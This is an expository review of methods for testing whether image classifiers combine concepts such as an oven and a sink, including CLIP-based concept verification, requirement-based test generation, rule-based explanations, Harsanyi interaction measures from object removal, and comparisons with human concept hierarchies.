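To check these formulas, a program needs a number for how strong "oven" is in an image. Mangal and colleagues get it from CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. CLIP contains two networks: one turns an image into a list of numbers (512 in the version they used), and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training on pairs of images and captions adjusts both networks so that an image and its own caption get similar lists. The measure of similarity is the cosine,

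cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

For each concept, the researchers insert its name into several dozen caption templates, such as "a photo containing a {}", and average CLIP's lists for the resulting captions. They measure the concept's strength in an image as the cosine between this average and the image's list. This step requires no annotated photographs.

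So far this measures how CLIP represents the image, but the classifier under test is a different network, a ResNet-18. It has two parts. The *encoder* turns an image into 512 numbers, and the *head*, a single layer, turns those numbers into class scores. The researchers therefore learn a translation from the encoder's numbers to CLIP's:

translated list = M × (encoder's list) + d.

The matrix M and the list d are chosen so that the translated lists come as close as possible to CLIP's lists for the same training photographs. On new photographs, the translation accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers (R² = 0.786). The strength of "oven" in the classifier is the cosine between the translated list and CLIP's average for "oven".

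### What held for trucks

They tried this on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, in which people have marked 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. The ResNet-18 labelled 96.7% of the test photographs correctly, and CLIP, used as a classifier, labelled 98.8%.

An attribute counted as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the training photographs of that class. Trucks have six relevant attributes: wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these with the 12 irrelevant ones gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, such as metallic > tail. The ten classes together have 522 such comparisons.

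The researchers then measured how often each comparison held for test photographs of the class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons involving text. The same exception appeared when they used CLIP's own numbers without the ResNet-18, so the failures on text are not good evidence of a fault in the ResNet-18. CLIP may represent text poorly, or some of the trucks may have no text on them.

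Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the same two networks in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. Among the 474 trucks that the ResNet-18 labelled correctly, metallic > tail also did poorly. They conclude that the network does not distinguish the two concepts well, but CLIP might also associate the word "tail" with tailgates and tail lights. In contrast, tail > beak held for many trucks, though neither concept was on the list of relevant attributes for trucks.

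Mangal and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the concept strengths match human understanding. This test is too easy, because strengths that reflected only the class would also pass it. If the strength for "wheels" rose for every truck and the strength for "ears" rose for every animal, wheels > ears would hold for all trucks, including those whose wheels are out of view. RIVAL-10's annotations would allow a stricter test that compares trucks with and without visible wheels.

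The same problem could easily affect kitchens. Here are some invented strengths for two photographs:

| Photograph | Oven | Sink | Bathtub | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with an oven and a sink | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Kitchen with an oven and no sink | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The strength of "sink" falls when there is no sink, but it stays above "bathtub" and "bed" because captions that mention sinks often describe kitchens. As a result, hasCon(sink) is true of both photographs, and a program would miss the violation in the second.

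### Searching for a counterexample

A proof has to cover inputs that nobody has photographed. To prove "predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears", Mangal and colleagues use a program to search a given region for a counterexample, meaning a list of encoder numbers that the head labels "truck" but for which "wheels" is not stronger than "ears". If the program finds none, the property holds throughout that region.

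Searching over the encoder's numbers instead of over pixels makes this feasible, since the program can ignore the many layers of the encoder. The cosines also simplify. Both sides of the comparison contain the length of the translated list z, which cancels, leaving

z · (wheels / ‖wheels‖) > z · (ears / ‖ears‖).

Both z and the class scores are linear functions of the encoder's numbers, so the search is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Each search took at most a few seconds.

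Choosing the region is harder, because the researchers would like it to contain exactly the lists that real photographs produce, and nobody knows how to describe that set mathematically. They instead use boxes, in which each of the 512 numbers can take any value between its lowest and highest among photographs of one kind. A box also contains combinations that no photograph produces. Suppose each list had only two numbers, two kitchen photographs gave (1, 5) and (5, 1), and oven > bathtub held whenever the numbers added up to more than 3. Both photographs would satisfy the property, but their box would also contain (1, 1), which violates it.

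Mangal and colleagues tested only comparisons that held for over 95% of training photographs. One box covered all photographs labelled "truck", and a smaller one covered only those labelled correctly. They also divided the class into 11 boxes, each for photographs that activated similar patterns of neurons. When a property failed, the program found its largest violation, ε. The violations were smaller in the box for correctly labelled photographs than in the box for all of them, and smaller still in the 11 boxes. *Rectangular > patterned* had the smallest violation, while *wheels > colored-eyes* had a large one. Every property held in two of the 11 boxes, but each of those two was a single point. The researchers acknowledge that properties hold only in small regions and attribute many violations to noise in the boxes.

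When they ran a similar analysis on CLIP itself, with boxes centred on the average photograph of a class, the program found a counterexample to every property. The violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. These sizes are hard to interpret because the size of a violation, ε, is the difference between two cosines multiplied by the length of z. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so a violation of 6 is partly due to the length of z.

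### What a proof through CLIP covers

If the program did prove "predict(kitchen) ⟹ oven > bathtub" over a reasonable region, the proof would be sound for the concept strengths as defined, as Mangal and colleagues point out. But it might not show that the classifier uses ovens.

One reason is that the proof may not depend on the classifier's head. If every list in the box satisfies oven > bathtub, the property holds whatever label the head gives. A tester can check this by rerunning the search without the condition that the label is "kitchen". If there is still no counterexample, the proof depends only on the box and isn't evidence of how the classifier decides. If counterexamples appear, the "kitchen" condition helps guarantee the concept comparison, which is better evidence that the label and the comparison are linked.

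The translation is trained to reproduce CLIP's numbers from the encoder's. If it did so perfectly for every image, the concept strengths would be the same as CLIP's. That would show that the classifier's encoder contains CLIP's information about ovens, but not that the head uses it. An imperfect translation might also lose the part of the encoder's numbers that separates ovens from cabinets. An R² of 0.786 doesn't rule this out, because it covers all of CLIP's numbers and not any particular concept.

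The translated lists seem to carry some information from the ResNet-18. In one case, the ResNet-18 labelled a plane "ship". CLIP recognised the plane when given the photograph directly, but labelled it "ship" when given the translated list. Mangal and colleagues use this as an example of imperfect translation. It is also slightly reassuring, because the translated list reproduced the ResNet-18's mistake instead of correcting it.

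Hu and colleagues examined 145 photographs that the ResNet-18 had mislabelled and CLIP had labelled correctly. For 84 of them (58%), CLIP still gave the right label from the translated list. In one, the translated list indicated a ship while the ResNet-18 answered "dog". The researchers attribute these 84 mistakes to the head and the other 61 to the encoder. To check this method, they gave random weights to a few neurons in each part of the network. When they damaged the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method was less successful at locating damage to one particular block of layers.

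These 84 photographs are good evidence that concepts read through CLIP can differ from what the head acts on. CLIP's captions and the translation together form a second classifier, which applies different weights to the same 512 numbers and can detect a ship when the ResNet-18's own head does not.

CLIP might also have trouble with combinations of concepts. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a later version could treat "wheels and metallic" as a single concept with its own captions. A tester could similarly use the caption "a photo of an oven and a sink", but would first need to check that CLIP gives lower scores to photographs with only one of the two. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that it is not, and sets out the properties that CLIP's lists would need in order to represent objects, their attributes and the layout of a scene.

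In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a vision-language model writes its findings and diagnoses for a medical image. A language model converts the findings into structured statements, and a logic solver checks the diagnoses against clinician-audited rules. The guarantee is similarly limited, since it covers the consistency of the report but not whether the findings match the image. A classifier built from readable rules doesn't need the conversion step, and *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) verifies properties such as "bald implies not wavy hair" directly on the learned rules of such a model.

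### Generating test images from requirements

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) test only a network's outputs. Their method, *RBT4DNN*, uses requirements of the form "If *precondition*, then the network shall *postcondition*". One requirement for ImageNet classifiers is that if an image shows a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, the network shall label it as a bird. Any of 59 bird labels satisfies this requirement. Requirements like this are deliberately lenient so that a violation is clearly a mistake.

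The method has three steps:

1. *Label the training images.* A program marks which terms from the requirements apply to each image. For faces and animals, it asks a vision-language model questions such as whether the object has feathers. For driving scenes, it uses a graph of the vehicles and lanes.
2. *Train an image generator.* The program selects the images that meet a precondition and uses them to adapt Flux, a model that produces images from text. Each requirement gets its own adapted version.
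3. *Generate and check.* The adapted generator makes new images from the precondition. The network under test processes them, and a program checks each output against the postcondition.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements: six for handwritten digits, six for faces, seven for simulated driving and four for ImageNet animals. The results depend on whether the generated images meet the preconditions, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to check for each term. The classifiers' average accuracy was 94.5%. The least accurate, for wavy hair, scored 70.8%, which the researchers traced to errors in the human labels. By the classifiers' labels, 91.9% of the images for the digit, face and driving requirements met their precondition, but the average for driving alone was 82.3%.

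Several of the researchers looked at 30 failures from each of the ten cases where the tested network passed less than 90% of the time. They agreed that all 300 images were realistic and disagreed about whether the precondition was met for only 1.7% of them. Judging their own images may have made them lenient, but they did find a serious problem in the tests of one requirement, that the car shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. All 30 failures had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The researchers then removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data. After that, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and its image also did not meet the precondition.

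This example also shows why their false-positive rates need careful reading. They calculate

false-positive rate = (share of tests that fail) × (share of failures that break the precondition).

The formula divides false alarms by all tests, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't mean most failures are real. The rate for the green-light requirement is 11.3%, although every failure the researchers examined was a false alarm. They report failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, but that count includes the green-light one.

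Other failures were more informative. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light. Many of those lights were far down the road, so the researchers suggest adding a distance to the requirement. An eyeglasses classifier missed plainly visible glasses, and the examples suggest the person's gender may have affected the result. Three ImageNet classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the animal tests. Some of their failures on insects were debatable, such as a moth on a daisy labelled "daisy".

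For the kitchen rule, the obvious requirement is "If the room has an oven and a sink, then the classifier shall label it kitchen". A classifier that uses "oven" alone or "oven OR sink" would also meet this requirement. RBT4DNN allows "no" in a precondition, so a tester could add two requirements: the classifier shall not label a room kitchen if it has an oven and no sink, or if it has a sink and no oven. The first would catch both wrong rules, but the tester would need images of rooms with an oven and no sink to adapt the generator. This might work even if such images are scarce, since the requirements for digits and faces used combinations that appeared in less than about 1% of the images.

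This requirement only makes sense if people would also refuse to call a room with an oven and no sink a kitchen. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used human performance to set the limits for its requirements. About 2,000 people tried to recognise objects in images altered by eight effects, including frost and blur. A classifier met the requirement if its accuracy did not drop when images were changed in ways that people could tolerate. The study did not cover combinations of objects, but a tester could set requirements for them in the same way.

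A classifier could pass all three tests without using the oven and the sink. Mozumder and colleagues want the generated images to have the same mix of other features as the training images that meet the precondition, and their measurements suggest that they largely succeeded. This makes the tests realistic but also preserves shortcuts. If rooms with ovens and sinks nearly always have wall cabinets in the training images, they will in the generated images too, and a classifier could pass by detecting the cabinets instead.

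### Explaining labels with an expert's rules

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses expert rules to explain individual predictions. Its system, FLUENT, is for people who know little about the subject, such as someone learning to identify bees. One rule describes a green metallic sweat bee as having a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hind-leg hair.

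FLUENT starts with a network that someone has already trained on a large image collection. It adds one head that predicts the label and separate heads that predict whether each concept is present. For each expert rule, it then calculates how well the rule fits these predictions, taking into account how often each head makes mistakes. If a rule specifies exactly which concepts are present and absent, the score is

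P(predicted label | rule's class) × product over the rule's concepts of [P(predicted state | true state) × P(true state)],

where the true states are those that the rule requires. For rules with OR, FLUENT adds up the products for all the combinations that satisfy the rule. It divides each score by the total for all rules and presents the highest result as the explanation, with that number as its confidence.

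Take two rules: "oven AND sink" for kitchens and "sink AND NOT oven" for bathrooms. Suppose each concept head is right 95% of the time, the label head is right 90% of the time, and each object appears in half of the photographs. For one photograph, the concept heads report both objects and the label head predicts "kitchen":

kitchen rule: 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.5) × (0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2031

bathroom rule: 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.5) × (0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0012

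FLUENT would give "oven AND sink" as the explanation for the label, with a confidence of 0.2031/0.2043, or about 99%. This calculation does not depend on how the label head reached its answer, so the explanation and confidence would be the same if the head had used only wall cabinets.

Suppose the label head predicts "bathroom" for the same photograph. The first factors swap, and the scores become about 0.023 for the kitchen rule and 0.011 for the bathroom rule. FLUENT would keep the label "bathroom" but explain it with the kitchen rule, at 68% confidence. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the rule interprets the predicted evidence in expert terms and is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process".

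The tests of FLUENT used 12 pretrained networks and two sets of images. One set was synthetic, with three classes, 16 invented concepts and six rules. The other had field photographs of three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group. The table gives the results for two of the networks, as percentages.

| Images and network | Correct labels | Correct rules | Correct labels implied by the rules |
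|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 69.7 | 85.3 |
| Synthetic, ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 |
| Bees, ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Bees, ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

The first row is strong evidence that a rule can fit a photograph without describing the classifier. The rules implied the correct label 85.3% of the time and the label head was correct only 39.0% of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least 46.3% of the images. On the bees, the rules did worse than the label head for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points.

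Even if the rule and the label agree, the model may not have learned the relationship, because the label head may not use the concepts that the network represents. FLUENT also highlights where each concept appears by blacking out patches of the image and finding the one that most reduces the concept head's score. The highlights show what the concept head responds to, but not what the label head uses.

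Mirhaji and colleagues report further problems with the bee results. Nobody checked which concepts were visible in each photograph. Every bumblebee is counted as having a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs, for example, and a rule is considered correct if it matches this template. All 600 test photographs were also used to estimate the label head's error rates, and 447 of them appear to share an observation with a training photograph. The confidence scores can also be misleading. ConvNeXt V2-L had an average confidence of 0.967 on the bees but chose the correct rule only 85.8% of the time. The researchers have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

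## Removing objects one at a time and together

A tester can check whether the oven and the sink affect the label by editing them out of the photograph. FLUENT doesn't test for this effect. The test needs four versions of the scene: with both objects, with only the sink, with only the oven, and with neither. Gu and colleagues masked objects in a similar way when they tested people. To test a classifier, the tester runs it on each version and compares the outputs, which doesn't require access to the network's internal numbers.

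### Four versions of one kitchen

Let v(oven) be the kitchen score when only the oven remains, and v(sink) the score when only the sink remains. The interaction is

v(both) − v(oven) − v(sink) + v(neither).

The interaction is the effect of the sink when the oven is present, v(both) − v(oven), minus its effect when the oven is removed, v(sink) − v(neither). In the earlier examples with neurons, the interaction was 4 for a strict AND and 0 for a network that adds points. For a strict OR, which gives 4 points if either object is present, it is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. A network that uses only the oven also has an interaction of 0, so a tester should report all four scores along with the interaction to distinguish it from a network that adds points.

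Removing objects only one at a time can be badly misleading. With the strict OR, removing either the oven or the sink alone changes nothing, so a tester might conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers the score by 4 points. With the strict AND, removing either one alone lowers the score by the full 4 points, so adding the two losses would give 8, twice the real effect of removing both.

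### Scores and probabilities

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the model's output. In an invented example, a classifier decides only between "kitchen" and "not kitchen", and converts its score v into a probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−v)).

| Objects left in the picture | Score | Probability of "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| sink only | −2 | 0.12 |
| oven only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
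| both | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With a probability threshold of 0.5, the classifier answers "kitchen" only when both the oven and the sink are present, so its decisions match oven AND sink exactly. In scores, however, the interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 − 3 = 0, because the oven adds 2.5 points and the sink adds 1, whatever else is in the picture. In probabilities, the interaction is about 0.17, because the sink's 1 point raises the probability by 0.07 without the oven and by 0.24 with it.

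So a conjunctive decision and an interaction in the score can each occur without the other. If the developer lowered the threshold to 0.3, the same classifier would follow the rule "oven alone", although nothing inside it had changed. Conversely, scores of −3, −2, 1 and 4 for the same four versions have an interaction of 2, but at a threshold of 0.5 the decision depends only on the oven.

Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to state the scale. The score is better for studying how the network combines evidence, and the probability is better for studying what a user sees. Some researchers use the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the score in this two-way example but not when there are more classes. Suppose the bathroom score starts at 0, a sink raises it by 2 and an oven lowers it by 2, while the kitchen and office scores stay at 0. No class score has an interaction, but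 the log odds of "kitchen" have one of about 0.87.

### More than two objects

The general formula for a set S of objects is the Harsanyi dividend:

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

Here v(T) is the score when only the objects in T remain, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of objects in the two sets. John Harsanyi introduced the dividend in game theory in 1963 to measure interactions between players. For two objects it is the interaction above. For an oven (o), a sink (s) and cabinets (c), it is

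v(osc) − v(os) − v(oc) − v(sc) + v(o) + v(s) + v(c) − v(none).

The answer for a pair can depend on what else is in the room. Take an invented network that gives 4 points if it detects at least two of the three objects:

| Cabinets | Oven and sink | Oven only | Sink only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| removed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| left in | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The network behaves like an AND for the oven and the sink when the cabinets are removed, and like an OR when they are present. The Harsanyi dividend for the pair is 4, because the formula uses versions of the image without the cabinets. A tester who edits images of real kitchens would normally leave the cabinets in and get −4. Both numbers are correct, but a report that gives only one would omit how the network behaves in the other case.

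The number of versions needed of each photograph also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten objects. *Learning to Understand* (2024) points out that an arbitrary function requires all of them. If most of the dividends are close to zero, though, a program can search for the few that matter using far fewer versions. In all three cases the paper examined, a small number of terms reproduced nearly all the variation in the output.

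### The smallest picture that keeps its label

Removing objects one after another until the label changes takes less computation. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tried this on a network trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They used photographs that the network labelled correctly and in which people had outlined the objects. At each step, a program removed the object whose removal lowered the correct class's score the least, and stopped when the label became wrong.

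The smallest bedroom pictures that kept their label still contained the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For art galleries, they contained paintings in 81% of cases. For bookstores, they contained a bookcase in 96%, books in 68% and shelves in 67%. If the bookstore percentages refer to the same set of pictures, at least 64% of those pictures contained both a bookcase and books.

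These results are good evidence that the network uses these objects, and the bookstore results suggest that it often needs more than one. They don't establish an interaction between objects, because a network that simply adds points for each object would also need several to reach its threshold. A bed also fills much of many bedroom photographs, so removing it may lower the score partly because so much of the picture has changed.

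The procedure also finds only one small picture per photograph. The network in the earlier example adds 3 points for an oven and 1 each for a sink and cabinets, and classifies a photograph as a kitchen when the total exceeds 3.5. The oven is enough with either the sink or the cabinets, and the pair that remains depends on which object the program removes first.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) introduces GEPC, a system that divides each photograph into small regions and searches for *minimal sufficient sets* of them. A set is sufficient if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when everything else is blurred. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. GEPC uses a beam search to find as many of these sets as it can, then combines them into rules for a whole class.

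To turn regions into words, people label the parts in a small share of the photographs, 15% for the bird and car collections. For each new photograph, the program finds a labeled one that looks similar, matches the two using the network's internal numbers, and copies the labels across. A set of regions might become "head AND wing AND beak". For each class, the program picks the set that applies to the most photographs, then the set that applies to the most remaining photographs, and so on. The result is a list of AND rules joined by OR, which Rathore and Tadepalli test by counting how many new photographs it covers.

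For kitchens, this method could distinguish an AND from an OR. A strict AND would give one minimal set, {oven, sink}, and a strict OR would give two, {oven} and {sink}. But the method would not distinguish an AND from a score that adds points for each object. In the invented probability table, neither object alone reaches 0.56, which is 90% of 0.62, so GEPC would return {oven, sink} even though the interaction in the score is zero.

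The copied labels are another source of error. They were right 84.28% of the time on average across 158 classes with known parts. If errors were independent and each named part depended on one region, all three labels in a three-part rule would be right about 60% of the time. GEPC's rules also have no NOT operator, so they can't express "sink AND NOT oven" for a bathroom.

Rathore and Tadepalli also built rules from spatial relations, such as "head above body". For birds and cars, these rules covered more photographs than rules based on parts alone, but for ImageNet they did not. The researchers left out relations involving the background, arguing that these give no meaningful insight. This is a strange choice for someone looking for shortcuts, because a rule that mentions a background object such as a cactus would be the most useful one. They warn that their rules cannot replace the model,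 since the same rule might hold for several classes.

### Recognising an object by its neighbours

Other experiments measure how much a network relies on the objects around the one it is supposed to recognise. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested a classifier that reports which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. They cut out one object at a time, using outlines drawn by people, and a second network, an *inpainter*, filled each hole with plausible background.

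The test compared pictures with only the keyboard removed to pictures that kept the keyboard but had something else removed, such as the monitor. A reliable keyboard detector should give the second kind a higher score. In one photograph, however, the model's keyboard score was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 with the keyboard but no monitors.

Averaged over all classes, 34% of cases failed this test for at least one neighbouring object. Photographs with many objects have more chances to fail by this measure, and the figure was 24% when Shetty and colleagues used the average score over all the neighbours instead. By the first measure, the failure rate was above 90% for "mouse" and above 50% for "sink", although the classifier did well on both by the usual measure of accuracy. A network can therefore report a sink largely because of the objects around it.

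Of the four versions, this test compares "sink only" with "oven only". Shetty and colleagues did not remove both objects from the same picture, so their results show dependence on context but can't show an interaction.

They also studied a network that labels every pixel in a scene. Removing a car noticeably changed how well the network labeled the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. They argue that flaws in the editing can't explain this, because removal affected only a few specific pairs of objects, and editing flaws would have affected all pairs. The argument has some force, but flaws could also differ between objects. For example, removing a car leaves a shadow on the road and a hole next to the sidewalk, while removing a lamp does not.

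The unedited photographs are more convincing. The overlap between the network's predicted sidewalk and the true one was 0.67 in photographs with cars and 0.40 in those without. For roads, it was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without. Streets without cars may also be harder to segment for other reasons, but the edited and unedited photographs have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

Edited pictures can also help correct the problem. When Shetty and colleagues trained the object classifier on them and penalised it for failing the keyboard test, the overall failure rate fell from 34% to 25%, and the rate for "mouse" fell from 95% to 36%. The classifier's average precision on real photographs of objects in unusual places rose from 0.50 to 0.52. Adding edited pictures without the penalty raised it to 0.54.

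### AND interactions in trained networks

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has measured interactions most thoroughly. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), Ren, Li and colleagues masked the parts of an input in every possible combination and calculated all the Harsanyi dividends. They proved that the dividends add up to the network's output for every masked version of the input. Most dividends were close to zero, and 10 to 100 were usually enough to approximate the output. They interpret each large dividend as an AND relationship that the network has learned.

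The proof alone doesn't support this reading. The sum works for any function, including a network with random weights, because with n parts there are as many dividends as masked versions. Li and Zhang, two members of the group, raise this objection themselves in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), asking whether the dividend is "just a mathematical transformation". They answer with four tests, generally treating an interaction as strong if it reaches 5% of the largest one.

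| If the interactions are real | What Li and Zhang found |
|---|---|
| only a few should matter for each input | about 20 to 80 were strong |
| the same ones should recur within a class | 30 to 100 interactions covered over 60–80% of the strong ones |
| other networks trained for the task should share them | 50–95% shared, against under 5% for random sets |
| each should push a class's inputs in one direction | usually the same direction over 80% of the time |

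Some of these tests are easy to pass. Random sets drawn from all possible combinations mostly contain large, unusual groups of parts, while single parts and pairs are likely to matter in any network. Random sets of matching size would be a fairer baseline. The measure of direction cannot fall below 50%, and an interaction that is strong in only one input scores 100%. Li and Zhang reduce this problem by giving frequent interactions more weight.

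Their experiments with corrupted data answer the objection better. As they increased the share of wrong labels in wireless-signal training data, fewer interactions recurred across inputs, and the direction of the interactions became less consistent. A purely mathematical effect would not depend on whether the labels were correct.

They also trained networks to tell birds from patches of background, and gave them a shortcut by colouring all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red. Interactions between several image patches were weaker than in networks trained on the original photographs. Weak interactions in a kitchen classifier could likewise mean that it uses a single cue, but they would also appear in a classifier that adds up separate scores for many sensible cues.

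In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove that only a few interactions matter when three conditions hold. The network has no interactions above a certain size, its confidence rises on average as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence does not collapse when part of the input is hidden. These conditions are plausible for photographs, where objects often hide one another. A network that required ten objects at once would violate them, because its score would stay flat until the tenth appeared.

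The most recent results are in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, by Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026). They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into a grid of 25 blocks, chose the ten with the highest activations, and ran all 1,024 combinations of showing or hiding those ten, while the other 15 stayed visible. This gives 2,048 possible effects, counting both AND and OR interactions. Across all their models, which included language models and a classifier of 3D shapes, the average number of strong effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997).

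This is compression, but it may not require large combinations of blocks. Ten blocks have 10 single effects and 45 pairs, so a model with just those 55 terms would be a useful comparison. The method is also designed to produce a short list, because it minimises the total size of the effects while keeping the error within a small tolerance.

The choice between AND and OR is partly a convention. A strict OR worth 4 points can be written as one OR effect of 4 or as three AND effects: 4 for the oven, 4 for the sink and −4 for the pair. Both descriptions give the right score for all four versions of the kitchen. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) chooses the sparsest description, on the principle that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what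 a network does. A large AND effect is therefore part of a short and accurate description of the outputs, but it does not establish that the network contains an AND.

The blocks in these photographs are not objects either, so someone has to look at what blocks 3 and 7 show before linking a strong effect for them to ovens. In some experiments, the group used named parts instead. For 50 faces with glasses and nine facial parts, the 100 most common interactions covered 83.0% of the strong ones. In scans of motorbikes, the pair "light AND front wheel" usually raised the score for "motorbike", which is close to the kind of result a tester would want for oven AND sink. But the group removes a part by moving all its points to the centre, which creates a clump that no real motorbike has.

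### When the network reacts to the edit

Every kind of removal can make the picture look strange. A grey box has sharp edges, blur is itself a visual pattern, and an inpainted patch may contain smears. If an oven is removed from a kitchen, its reflection may remain in the floor tiles. Even a perfect edit can produce an unusual room, with a gap in the row of cabinets where the oven stood. If the model's kitchen score falls, the cause may be the missing oven or the strange picture.

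In the group's own work, Ren, Li and colleagues write that the number of strong interactions depends on the replacement values used for masking as well as on the network. They adjust those values within a small range to make the interactions sparser, and describe the best choice of values as an open problem.

The interaction formula cancels some of this damage. For example, the network that adds points has true scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If each edit lowers the score by 1 point, the unedited picture still scores 4, the two pictures with one edit score 2 and 0, and the picture with two edits scores −2. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, which is correct. But if a second edit does no further harm because the picture already looks odd after the first, the last score is −1 and the interaction is 1. The tester would then report a small AND that came entirely from the editing.

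One remedy is to make the same number of edits to all four versions. In the version that keeps both objects, the tester removes two irrelevant items that match the oven and the sink in size and position, such as a framed picture and a patch of bare wall. In each version with one object missing, the tester removes one such item, and in the version with neither object, none. The tester should check on other photographs that these items have little effect on the network's output.

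Removing an object with a generative image editor looks more natural than covering it with a grey box, and recent studies have begun to use these editors. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to compare what matters most in descriptions by people and by vision-language models. The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on an object's size, visual prominence and whether it was in the centre, and less on whether it was a person. This is a reason to match control edits by size and position.

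The study reports two problems with its method. The editor fills the hole with what it predicts belongs there, so the change in the description may partly reflect the editor. It may also alter the picture outside the hole, perhaps more so when the removed object is larger. The researchers therefore remade all the edited pictures with an older inpainter of a different design, and the differences between people and models remained. Those differences are therefore unlikely to come from a fault in only one editor, but both editors could share a fault.

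A generative image editor tends to fill a hole with what usually appears in those surroundings. *Visual Jenga* (2025) uses this tendency to measure how much an object depends on its surroundings. It masks the object, has a generative model refill the hole several times, and treats the object as less dependent if the refills vary widely. The same tendency is a particular problem when removing objects from kitchen scenes, because the editor may well fill an oven-shaped hole between two counters with another oven. A tester has to look at each edited picture, or run a separate detector on it, to confirm that the oven is gone and the sink has not changed.

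The reverse test, showing the oven and the sink on a blank background, can change whether a model recognises the objects at all. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested two models on single objects shown this way. The models named the scene correctly in 96.2% and 97.0% of full photographs. From one object alone, they could often suggest a plausible kind of scene but not the exact one. On the blank background, one model's accuracy at naming objects fell from 91% to 76%, while the other's rose from 62% to 71%. So if a kitchen classifier fails on an isolated oven, the reason may be that it didn't recognise the oven, not that it also needs a sink.

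The tester can also ask people whether the edited pictures look natural, and compare the results with those for unedited photographs of kitchens without a visible sink.

Measuring the interaction reliably takes many scenes. If imperfections add a random error of about 1 point to each of the four scores, the interaction for one scene has an error of about 2 points. Averaging over 100 scenes reduces this to about 0.2. The tester should also report how much the interaction varies between scenes, because an average of zero could come from a network that always adds points for each object separately or from one that acts like an AND in half the scenes and like an OR in the rest.

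## Comparing a model's concept relations with human categories and associations

Removing objects can show whether a classifier combines an oven with a sink, but people also relate concepts in ways that aren't conjunctions. An oven is a kind of appliance, which psychologists call a taxonomic relation. An oven also goes together with a sink, because the same rooms tend to have both, and psychologists call this a thematic relation.

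Similarity and association need different tests. If a network treats ovens and refrigerators as similar, it should confuse them with each other more often than with towels. Confusion is a poor test of association, because a network that has learned that ovens and sinks go together should still tell them apart. Testers instead check whether the two objects produce similar internal activations, or whether the network's response to one rises when the other is present.

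### Summing probabilities up a hierarchy

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use only a model's output probabilities to test whether it has learned "is a kind of" relationships. They start from an existing human-made hierarchy, such as WordNet, a database that links English words to broader and narrower ones. In this hierarchy, which they call the human *abstraction graph*, each node is a concept and each link leads from a specific concept to a broader one.

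For each image, a program gives every class node the probability that the classifier assigned to that class. It then works upward and adds the values of the narrower concepts to the broader ones. The result is a *fitted* graph for that image. Here are two invented photographs, for a scene classifier with seven classes in three groups:

| Concept | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Home room (sum) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
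| – kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| – bathroom | 0.2 | 0 |
| – bedroom | 0.2 | 0 |
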